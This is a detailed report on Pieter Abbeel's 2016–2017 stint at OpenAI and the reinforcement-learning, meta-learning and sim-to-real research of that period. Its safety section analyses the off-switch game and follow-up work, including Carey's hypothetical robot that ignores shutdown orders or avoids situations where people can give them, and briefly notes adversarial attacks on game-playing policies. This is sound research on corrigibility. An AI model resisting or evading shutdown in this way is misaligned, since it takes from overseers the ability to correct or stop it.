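# Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI in 2016–2017

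## How Abbeel came to OpenAI in 2016

Pieter Abbeel, born in Antwerp in 1977, is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on robots that learn. He was an adviser to OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, when it was announced in December 2015. In 2016 he took leave from Berkeley to work there full-time. He left less than a year and a half later, in autumn 2017, to found a robotics company, Embodied Intelligence, later renamed Covariant. During his time there, OpenAI was a nonprofit of about fifty people, and much of its early work, like Abbeel's, was on how machines can learn to act by trial and error.

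### From Stanford to deep reinforcement learning

Abbeel studied electrical engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium, then went to Stanford University, intending to take only a master's degree. He stayed for a doctorate and became the first PhD student of Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher then in his first year as a professor. His thesis, finished in 2008, dealt with apprenticeship learning, in which a robot learns from human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from its own attempts. According to the University of Hong Kong's biographical page *Pieter Abbeel*, his robots have learned advanced helicopter aerobatics. Berkeley hired him in 2008, and he founded the Robot Learning Lab there.

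To see how RL works, take a robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole. Twenty times a second, say, its computer reads the joint angles and a camera image and must choose how hard to drive each motor. The rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does is the policy. In the work that follows it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Nobody writes instructions for moving the arm. The programmer writes only a reward, a number that the computer works out at every step, for instance 1 when the peg goes in and 0 otherwise. Training is then a search for the weights θ that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

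J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many attempts, and γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes an early success worth more than a late one.

In each round of the search, the arm makes a batch of attempts, which vary because the policy assigns probabilities to movements instead of fixing on one. The algorithm then compares the reward that followed each action with the policy's average reward from the same situation. It adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average actions more likely, and the arm starts again with the new policy.

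Learning is difficult when the reward is sparse, meaning that the robot receives it only on success. Suppose the untrained arm gets the peg into the hole by luck once in 10,000 attempts. There is then about a 90% chance that a thousand attempts will all fail. If they do, every action has earned the same reward of zero, so none is better than average and there is no basis for adjusting the weights. The programmer can add smaller rewards along the way, such as a few points for every centimetre closer to the hole. But that requires guessing in advance what progress looks like, and a wrong guess can reward the arm for holding the peg against the table just beside the hole. The other remedy is better exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they lead to.

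Abbeel began using neural networks in his robot work around 2013. In a 2022 interview with the ACM, the computing society that had awarded him its 2021 Prize in Computing, he traced the change to late 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students showed that a large network could learn from labelled examples to recognise what is in a picture. Abbeel's group wanted robots to carry out multi-step tasks, which have no labelled right answers. They asked whether the same kind of network could improve RL and, in response, developed an algorithm called Trust Region Policy Optimization.

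The algorithm deals with a difficulty peculiar to learning by trial and error. An image classifier that takes a bad training step still sees the same pictures afterwards. A robot that takes one gets a worse policy, and the worse policy then collects the data for the next step, so a single careless update can ruin a training run. Trust Region Policy Optimization therefore limits how far the policy may move at once. At each round it solves

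maximise E[(π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s,a)], subject to E[KL(π_old ‖ π_new)] ≤ δ

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The term A(s,a), the advantage, is how much better that action turned out than the old policy's average. KL is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, and δ is a small limit that the researcher sets. In words: make the good actions more likely, but do not change the policy's behaviour by more than δ in any one round.

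With this method, simulated bodies learned to walk, run, slither and hop. Abbeel told the ACM that Google's laboratory DeepMind was developing similar ideas in parallel, for Atari games and Go, and he described the early advances as shared between Berkeley and DeepMind. He was recalling work he had taken part in some eight years earlier, and other groups might divide the credit differently. His account does explain why a new laboratory interested in RL would want someone from Berkeley.

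### The announcement of December 2015

Trust Region Policy Optimization had five authors, including Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Abbeel's doctoral student John Schulman, who was first author. All three appear in OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December 2015, which Conn (2015) reproduced in full in *OpenAI Announced*. Schulman, who had not quite finished his PhD, was a founding member. Abbeel and Levine were advisers, along with the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka. Ilya Sutskever, a former collaborator of Hinton's, was research director, and Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs.

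Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the text with the rest of the team, described a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. This fell short of a promise to publish, but OpenAI committed itself a little further in its 2016 application to the American tax authorities, excerpted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. There it stated that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis" and had no plans to help develop commercial products. Doctoral students need publications to get their degrees and their next jobs, so these terms would have made it much easier for a professor with students to come over from a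 university without giving up its way of working.

The donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. In 2016 it spent $11.2 million, including $7.1 million on pay and benefits and $2.3 million on cloud computing, according to Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American nonprofits. OpenAI listed "building a safety team" among the year's accomplishments.

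### The hiring

OpenAI wrote in its post welcoming Abbeel to the staff that he had given advice "since before OpenAI was born" and was now taking leave from Berkeley to work there full-time. One research aim of the collaboration was to combine unsupervised learning with RL, which OpenAI believed "could address fundamental limitations in today's RL algorithms". Unsupervised learning means learning the structure of data without labels or rewards, for example by training a network to predict the next frame of a video.

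It did not specify the limitations, but the peg-and-hole example suggests one. In a ten-second attempt, the arm's camera takes 200 pictures, and at the end the robot receives one reward, usually zero. RL on its own learns almost nothing from such an attempt. An unsupervised method can still learn from the pictures what a peg looks like, how it moves when the gripper moves, and which situations the robot has rarely seen. A policy that starts with this knowledge should need fewer successes to learn the task, and a measure of unfamiliarity can guide exploration before the robot has succeeded.

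Abbeel still held a version of this long-term aim years later. In the 2022 interview, he told the ACM that RL had made tremendous progress with specialist agents, which master a single game or way of walking after very long training. He wanted agents that choose for themselves what is worth trying, with little human effort, and can then learn a specific task quickly. He called this the most interesting academic question he had.

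Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* dates Abbeel's joining to 26 April 2016, apparently based on the welcome post. That was the day before the release of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of simulated environments on which researchers could compare RL algorithms. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times story based on OpenAI's tax filing, gives a later date of June 2016. Both dates could be right if OpenAI announced the hiring in April and Abbeel began work after the spring semester. June is the better date for the start of his full-time work, and April for the public news of it.

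Abbeel's pay also suggests a June start. OpenAI reported $425,000 for him in 2016, which Siviq breaks down into $175,000 in base salary and a $250,000 bonus, for a forty-hour week under the title "Technical Staff". If he began at the start of June, his base salary corresponds to exactly $300,000 a year, compared with about $260,000 if he began in late April. The round figure seems more likely, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, not from a contract.

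The sum was high for OpenAI. Only Sutskever, at $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI had recruited from Google in March and paid a little over $800,000, earned more that year. They and Abbeel were the only people in the filing with a bonus. It was less unusual in the wider industry. Metz reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at the big technology companies. OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had no stock options to offer.

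### Former students at the laboratory

Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI start-up Skymind, told Metz that a company that hires a star is also "hiring everyone they attract". In Abbeel's case the attraction worked both ways, since Schulman, whose doctorate he had supervised, was there before him. Schulman had helped set up the laboratory and had been on the staff since its founding. The tax filing lists him as "Senior Researcher", with a salary of $275,000. He went on to lead the RL team.

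Two more of Abbeel's doctoral students, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, first came as interns. In its January 2017 *Team update*, OpenAI reported a staff of 45 and welcomed both as full-time members, along with five other former interns. Chen and Duan did research on RL and learning to learn, much of it in papers with Schulman and Abbeel. Both later left with Abbeel to start the company. Rein Houthooft, another co-author of those papers, was in the same group of interns.

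According to Brockman's *Team update*, Jie Tang had worked in Abbeel's Berkeley laboratory on autonomous helicopters, on perception with cameras that measure depth as well as colour, and on programs that play the strategy game StarCraft. Before joining OpenAI, he spent almost five years at Dropbox, where he led the team responsible for the software that syncs files across hundreds of millions of computers. By January 2017 he was signing OpenAI's staff announcements together with Brockman. Brockman's post also welcomed Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano's background was in the theory of optimisation and online learning, and he did not come from Abbeel's robot laboratory.

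By the start of 2017, OpenAI's staff of 45 included Abbeel and at least four others from his laboratory: Schulman, Chen, Duan and Tang.

### Berkeley work and OpenAI work

This overlap makes it hard to separate OpenAI's work in these months from Berkeley's. Abbeel kept his Berkeley professorship throughout, and in 2016, the year he went on leave, he also became co-director of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab. When he appeared on the TWIML AI Podcast's *Reinforcement Learning Deep Dive with Pieter Abbeel* (2017) in June, a year into the job, the host's episode notes introduced him as both a professor at Berkeley and a research scientist at OpenAI. OpenAI (2018) referred to his stay as a "sabbatical".

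His students were in a similar position. A doctoral student could begin a project at Berkeley in the spring, continue it as an intern at OpenAI in the summer and publish it in the autumn with an adviser who worked at both. Many papers from this time began at Berkeley, and many list both affiliations. Some of Abbeel's papers from 2016 and 2017 have no connection to OpenAI except that one of the authors worked there.

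From here on, this report gives the affiliation printed on each paper. This rule is rough, because authors list the institution they work for, or want to credit, at the time of publication, and that may not be where they had the idea or whose computers they used. But it relies on what the authors recorded at the time, and it avoids crediting OpenAI with everything Abbeel published while he was on its payroll.

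## Research of 2016 and early 2017: exploration, learning to learn and safety

OpenAI said it hired Abbeel to combine unsupervised learning with RL, and a paper from May 2016, *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), already reflects that aim. It describes an agent that earns a bonus whenever it learns something about how its surroundings behave. The paper came out only weeks after OpenAI announced the hiring, so the team must have done most of the work before Abbeel started there full-time. The team consisted of Rein Houthooft and Filip De Turck of Ghent University, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan (who publish as Xi Chen and Yan Duan), Schulman and Abbeel. All except De Turck listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as affiliations.

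### A bonus for learning

Alongside its policy, the agent trains a second network, which predicts the next situation from the present one and the chosen action. This training needs no labels or rewards, because the next observation shows whether the prediction was right. An ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The one in VIME is a Bayesian neural network, which has a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and so stands for a whole range of possible models of the world. The range is wide at first and narrows as data come in. After every step, the agent computes how far the latest observation shifts these "beliefs", and adds the result to its reward:

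r' = r + η · KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

Here r is the ordinary reward, and η, set by the researcher, determines how much learning counts relative to reward. KL is the measure of difference that Trust Region Policy Optimization uses to limit changes in the policy, applied here to the weights of the predicting network. If the mean of a single weight moves by d while its standard deviation stays at σ, the KL term is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 gives a bonus of 0.5 before multiplying by η, and a move of 0.05 gives a hundredth of that.

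With the bonus, failed attempts at the peg-and-hole task no longer all receive the same reward. An attempt in which the arm knocks the peg over for the first time receives more than one in which it moves through empty air again, so the RL algorithm can make the more informative attempts more likely. As the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks, leaving mainly the ordinary reward.

A simpler way to reward novelty is to count how often the agent has been in each situation, but this becomes impractical when situations are continuous. Houthooft and colleagues gave the example of a simulated walker whose situation and action together take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each into only ten bins would need a table with 10²⁶ entries. In 2015, Abbeel, Levine and Bradly Stadie had proposed another simpler bonus, equal to the size of the prediction error. But some things, such as static on a screen,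 stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them, so the error never goes away. An ideal learner soon stops changing its beliefs about static. VIME only approximates such a learner, since an exact update would require summing over every possible setting of the model's weights. It assumes a separate bell curve for each weight and estimates how far its beliefs shift with one quick optimisation step.

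The VIME paper tested the method on three simulated tasks with sparse rewards, using Trust Region Policy Optimization to train the policy. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to run more than five units forward. Each task gave a reward of 1 for success and nothing for getting closer. Over ten runs per task, an agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never reached the goal. An agent using the prediction-error bonus also did badly, while one using VIME succeeded in most cases. On a harder task, in which a swimming robot of two segments has to gather apples and avoid bombs, the agent using VIME learned coherent swimming movements before any reward had guided it.

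VIME's advantage was smaller where the programmer had already supplied helpful intermediate rewards, and it disappeared on the easy task of balancing a pole. The method also depends on η, which makes the agent explore at the expense of its task if set too high and has no effect if set too low. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reviews a comparison with a simpler method that compresses each situation into a short code and counts the codes, which avoids the enormous table. Counting did about as well as VIME on the car, worse on the cheetah and better on the swimmer.

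A month later the same group, with Sutskever in place of De Turck, published a paper on unsupervised learning with no RL in it. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) builds on Goodfellow's generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Nothing in that training makes any one of the random numbers correspond to a meaningful feature of the image. InfoGAN therefore sets a few of them apart as a code c and adds a term to the generator's objective, −λ·I(c; x), where x is the image, λ is a weighting factor and I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code. Since the generator minimises its objective, it must now produce images from which a third network can recover c. When InfoGAN was trained on handwritten digits with a ten-way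 code and two continuous ones, the ten-way code came to control which digit was drawn, matching the true classes with 5% error even though the training used no labels. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. On images of faces the codes separated pose from lighting, and on photographs of celebrities they captured glasses, hairstyles and emotions. The researchers had to choose the number and kind of codes, and ten was a good guess for digits. They named policy learning as a possible use of such representations, but experimented only on images. All six listed Berkeley and OpenAI as their affiliations.

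### Learning to learn

A curious agent still learns every new task from scratch. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the best Atari-playing systems needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play per game, while a human tester needed two hours. They attributed the difference to prior knowledge. To address it, they used meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which an agent trains on many related tasks until it can learn another from little experience. Duan, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as affiliations, while the statistician Peter Bartlett listed only Berkeley and Sutskever only OpenAI.

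The policy in RL² is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of internal numbers, its activations, from one step to the next as a working memory. During training, the agent gets several episodes in a randomly drawn task, such as a maze. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. An ordinary RL algorithm, again Trust Region Policy Optimization, then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

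That sum leads the agent to explore. If only the first episode counted, looking around a maze would be worthwhile only as far as it helped the agent find the exit in that episode. When later episodes count too, the agent can use what it found in the first one again. Nobody programs a rule for how much to explore. The agent thus learns through two processes, a slow one that changes the weights over thousands of tasks and a fast one that takes place in the activations while the weights stay fixed. The name RL² refers to this use of RL to produce an RL algorithm.

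The simplest test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where the player must divide a fixed number of pulls between trying machines and playing the best one so far. Mathematicians have studied it for decades, so there are good hand-designed strategies to compare with. The next test used small random decision problems with ten situations and five actions, in episodes of ten steps. The scores are average total rewards:

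| Task | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Decision problem, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Decision problem, 50 episodes | 499.7 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| Decision problem, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

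RL² matched or beat the rival methods in short tests but fell behind in long ones. Duan and colleagues attributed its lead in short tests to having learned to stop exploring sooner, since ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in a decision problem. Most of the rival methods aim at good long-run results, so short tests did not suit them. To find out why RL² did worse in long tests, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, the best strategy in the largest bandit problem. The network then performed as well as the Gittins index itself. It could therefore represent a better strategy, but the slow RL algorithm had failed to find it.

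In the last experiment the agent had to find a target in a maze from camera images alone. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 new ones. Its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had remembered something. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. But sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again, and it did not improve further after the second episode. These figures come from the best training run, and the runs varied greatly with the random starting weights. The fast learning also required a lot of training, up to 1,000 rounds on batches of 250,000 samples for the bandit agents, and the resulting skill covers only tasks like those in training.

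*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, March 2017) took the opposite approach. Its method, MAML, keeps ordinary gradient descent, θ' = θ − α∇L(θ), and uses the many training tasks only to find starting weights θ from which one or a few steps are enough to learn a new task. RL² can in principle learn any way of learning that fits in its memory, but its weights are fixed once training ends, whereas MAML works with any network trained by gradient descent and can keep improving if more data arrive. Abbeel was the only one of the three to list OpenAI as an affiliation, alongside Berkeley. Later in 2017 he and his colleagues also applied meta-learning to imitation.

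Learning in activations has since spread beyond these small problems. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents RL² as a precursor to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world within a few attempts. Large language models also learn tasks from examples in their prompts while their weights stay fixed, although this ability comes largely from training to predict text, not from RL over a set of tasks.

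### The off-switch game

In all this work the reward was given, and the question was how to collect more of it. Abbeel also worked with three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, on what happens when the reward is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot could resist even without a survival instinct, because it cannot complete its task once it is off. Earlier work had tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch, whereas this paper looks for conditions under which the agent would prefer to keep the switch working. Abbeel was the only one of the four to list OpenAI as an affiliation.

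In their model a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities for it. The robot's goal is to do well by the person, and it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth E[U] on average. It can turn itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the switch. A rational person allows it exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U,0) is at least as large as both U and 0, and therefore

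E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields an expected 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting yields an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the robot when U is negative. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by letting the person veto its action.

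The result depends on pressing the switch giving the robot information about U. If lightning might turn the robot off regardless of U, waiting gains it nothing. The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With a 99% chance of +10, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9, and at 100% the two are equal.

### Objections and replies

People make mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, who should not be given an off-switch. If the person in the numerical example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is 0.01. In this example, the robot defers only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended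 the calculation to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves worked out a case in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(overruled)

The slope is how steeply the person's chance of saying yes rises with U, and it roughly measures how good their judgement is. The last term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. More uncertainty and better human judgement both favour waiting. But a robot made as uncertain as possible stops being useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that designers should aim for uncertainty that matches the evidence.

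A robot that is certain and wrong is a more serious problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game with a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot counts the −50 as +54. This robot expects a good outcome from the risky action whatever the person wants, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop, and it carries on. The −50 outcome then occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, so the average payoff is negative however the person gives orders. If the robot has a built-in shutdown command, separate from its reasoning about values, the person can earn 0.9 on average. Even that fails if the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the person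 can give the command.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had offered a partial answer a few months earlier in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, written by Abbeel's three *Off-Switch* co-authors and Milli, without Abbeel. They argued that a robot that works out what a fallible person wants can serve her better than one that follows every order. They also found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommended including too much in the model rather than too little. With a suitable method of inference, they added, a robot should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so if it would disobey that order, this is a sign that its model is missing something and that it should defer.

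This catches some errors, but Carey replied that the robot still cannot be corrected on the rest. Carey has the stronger argument, because people reach for an off-switch when part of the design has already failed, and the theorem holds only if the robot's beliefs have not failed too. The theorem gives a good reason to build machines that are uncertain about their goals, but it is, in Carey's words, "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

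Russell returned to the subject with Garber, Subramani and colleagues in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of an operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is running. Code for the older version does little harm on the newer one, but code for the newer version crashes the older one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the newer version, the payoff is 1.75. The best policy for both of them is therefore one in which the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

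Communication can also fail. In an example from Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), an assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like a certain hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so a 2% chance of mishearing the answer is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. Neth also objects that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly, which may not be true of real machines.

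*The Off-Switch Game* notes another limit. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from them and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of other sources among the conditions on which the result depends, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

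### Other safety papers and public statements

Abbeel's other safety papers of 2017 were closer to the systems his group was training. In February, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, by Sandy Huang, Goodfellow, Duan, Abbeel and a colleague, showed that tiny changes to the screen image can sharply lower the scores of policies trained to play Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, written with Joshua Achiam, David Held and Aviv Tamar, extended Trust Region Policy Optimization to tasks with a limit on some separate quantity, such as damage, and was designed to keep policies within that limit during training as well as afterwards. *Inverse Reward Design*, published in November with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and Smitha Milli, treated the reward a programmer writes as evidence of what the programmer wanted, so that a robot can be cautious in situations the programmer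 had not thought of.

The record contains little of what Abbeel himself said about AI risk in these months. The closest thing to a statement from him is the opening of *The Off-Switch Game*, which calls the ability to turn a system off "one of the primary tools" for reducing the risk from a misbehaving AI. He was one of four authors and not the first, so this is weak evidence of how worried he was.

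## Research of 2017: robots and groups of agents trained in simulation

The agents in VIME and RL² ran only in simulation. In 2017 much of Abbeel's research at OpenAI dealt with physical robots, above all with sim-to-real transfer, which means training in a simulator and then using the result on a real machine.

### Why robots were short of data

A robot arm has to produce its own experience in real time, whereas a network that recognises pictures can learn from photographs that people have already taken and labelled. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a robot might need thousands of hours to gather the millions of samples that deep RL often learns from, and that random exploration can be dangerous on real hardware. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics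 Randomization*, used about 100 million samples to teach an arm to push a puck across a table. At 25 actions a second, a physical arm would have needed more than six weeks of non-stop pushing to collect them, but the simulator took eight hours on 100 processor cores. A simulator also tracks where every object is, so each picture it draws comes with a correct label without anyone having to add it.

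But robots trained in simulation often failed in reality. Roboticists call the difference between the two the reality gap. Tuning a simulator to match measurements of the robot is slow and error-prone, and even a well-tuned simulator leaves out things like bending parts, play in the gears and wear. Its images also lack the detail and noise of a real camera's. RL makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on a mistake in the physics. If the simulated table is a little too slippery, the policy learns to push a puck too weakly for the real table, and the puck stops short.

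### Varying the simulator at random

Tobin and colleagues used a crude simulator rather than a more accurate one, and changed it at random for every training picture, a method called domain randomization. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the network would handle real images as well as it handled the simulated variations. Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a small drone with a policy trained on varied simulated scenes, but avoiding walls takes less precision than picking up objects.

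The network had to find the position of a particular object, such as a cone or a cube, from a single camera picture of a table. For each training picture, the program put the object and up to ten others at random places on the table. It moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, so nobody had to measure exactly where the real camera stood. It also changed the lights and gave every surface, including the floor and the robot, a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checked pattern, so the pictures looked nothing like a laboratory.

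Giving the simulated cube a new colour in every picture can help because the network then has to rely on shape, which the real cube shares. If the simulated cube is always red, the network can learn to find it by its colour, and then it fails on a wooden cube.

Tobin and colleagues tested the networks on 480 webcam pictures of eight geometric objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. Accuracy fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Leaving the extra objects out of training had a larger effect, raising the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The researchers had expected to need a network already trained on real photographs, but one that started from random weights did nearly as well when trained on enough simulated pictures.

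They then connected two of the most accurate networks to a real arm, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials on increasingly cluttered tables. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with a can of Spam among other groceries. Only the vision was learned. Standard software planned the arm's movements, and the height of the table was fixed in advance. Tobin and colleagues left tasks with more contact or higher precision to future work, and an error of 1.5 cm would be far too large for putting a peg into a hole. Abbeel and Tobin listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as affiliations (Abbeel also listed ICSI), and the other four listed only OpenAI.

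In October 2017, Peng and colleagues, including Abbeel, who again listed both institutions, extended the idea from images to physics. They varied 95 quantities, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. Their policy had a working memory, like that of RL², that let it infer the physics it was dealing with. It succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on a real arm, while a policy without memory, trained without the variation, failed all ten of its trials.

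### Learning a task from one demonstration

RL also needs a reward for each new task, and showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing a reward. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce what a demonstrator does. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats every moment of a demonstration as a labelled example that pairs a situation with the right action. The resulting policy usually handles a single task, and the next task needs a new set of demonstrations.

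In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied meta-learning to this problem. Their policy π(a|o,d) chooses an action a from the current observation o and a complete demonstration d. Each training example uses two demonstrations of the same task, with the blocks starting in different places. The network receives the whole first demonstration and the observation from one moment of the second, and has to output the action the demonstrator took at that moment. Copying the movements of the first demonstration wouldn't work because the blocks are in different places, so the network has to infer the goal of that demonstration.

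The tasks all consisted of stacking blocks with a robot arm. In one of them, written "ab cd ef gh", the arm builds four towers of two blocks, with A on B, C on D and so on. The policy itself has three parts:

1. The demonstration network condenses the demonstration, which can be thousands of steps long. During training it throws away 95% of the steps at random. For the rest, it relates the position of each block to those of the others.
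2. The context network compares the present situation with the condensed demonstration to find the stage the task has reached, and picks out the blocks that matter now. For this it uses attention, a technique from machine translation that computes a weighted average of many inputs, with learned weights that concentrate on the relevant ones. Its output has the same size however many blocks there are.
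3. The manipulation network, a small ordinary network, turns that output into a movement.

Duan and colleagues trained the policy on 140 tasks with between two and ten blocks and tested it on 43 others. A hand-written program supplied 1,000 demonstrations of each training task. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of a policy trained by behavioural cloning with those of the program it imitated. A stage means putting one block on another.

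| Stages | Policy, training tasks | Program, training tasks | Policy, new tasks | Program, new tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | – | – |
| 2 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | – | – |
| 4 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| 6 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| 7 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| 8 | – | – | 24.0 | 29.0 |

The policy did about as well on new tasks as on those it had trained on. It did worse on longer tasks, as did the program it imitated. An analysis of the failures suggests that the policy was better at inferring the task from a demonstration than at stacking the blocks. In tasks with seven stages, 48.7% of attempts ended in a handling error that the policy could not undo, such as knocking a block off the table, and only 0.9% ended in a wrong arrangement.

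It also used the whole demonstration. The finished towers are enough to define the task, but a version of the policy that received only the final state succeeded in 35.9% of new six-stage tasks, compared with 50.6% for a version trained in the same way that received the full demonstration. Duan and colleagues suggested that the final state doesn't show which block to stack first.

The learning was "one-shot" only in its last step, after the policy had trained on 140,000 demonstrations of closely related tasks. The policy received the exact coordinates of the blocks rather than images. The tests presumably took place in simulation, since there were 100 trials for each of 183 tasks. Duan and colleagues wanted to move on to camera images and to a much broader range of tasks, which they called the most important next step. Duan, Abbeel and Jonathan Ho listed Berkeley as their affiliation, with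 a note that they had done the work while at OpenAI. Four of the other five authors, including Sutskever, listed only OpenAI, and Bradly Stadie listed both.

### Turning failures into successes

Demonstrations and VIME's bonus for learning are two ways to deal with sparse rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a third, HER, which needs neither a demonstrator nor a measure of novelty. HER stores each failed attempt a second time, as a success at the goal it happened to reach. Similarly, a hockey player who shoots wide to the right has still learned how to hit a net further to the right.

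They first tried it on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the agent has n flips to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets a reward of −1 for each step that doesn't reach the target. There are 2ⁿ possible rows, and an attempt visits at most n + 1 of them, so an agent flipping at random finds the target with a probability of at most (n + 1)/2ⁿ. With 13 bits that limit is about one in 585, which is rare but often enough to learn from. With 40 bits it is about one in 27 billion. Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed out that a bonus for novelty, such as VIME's, doesn't help here, because the agent already sees new rows all the time and there are too many to explore.

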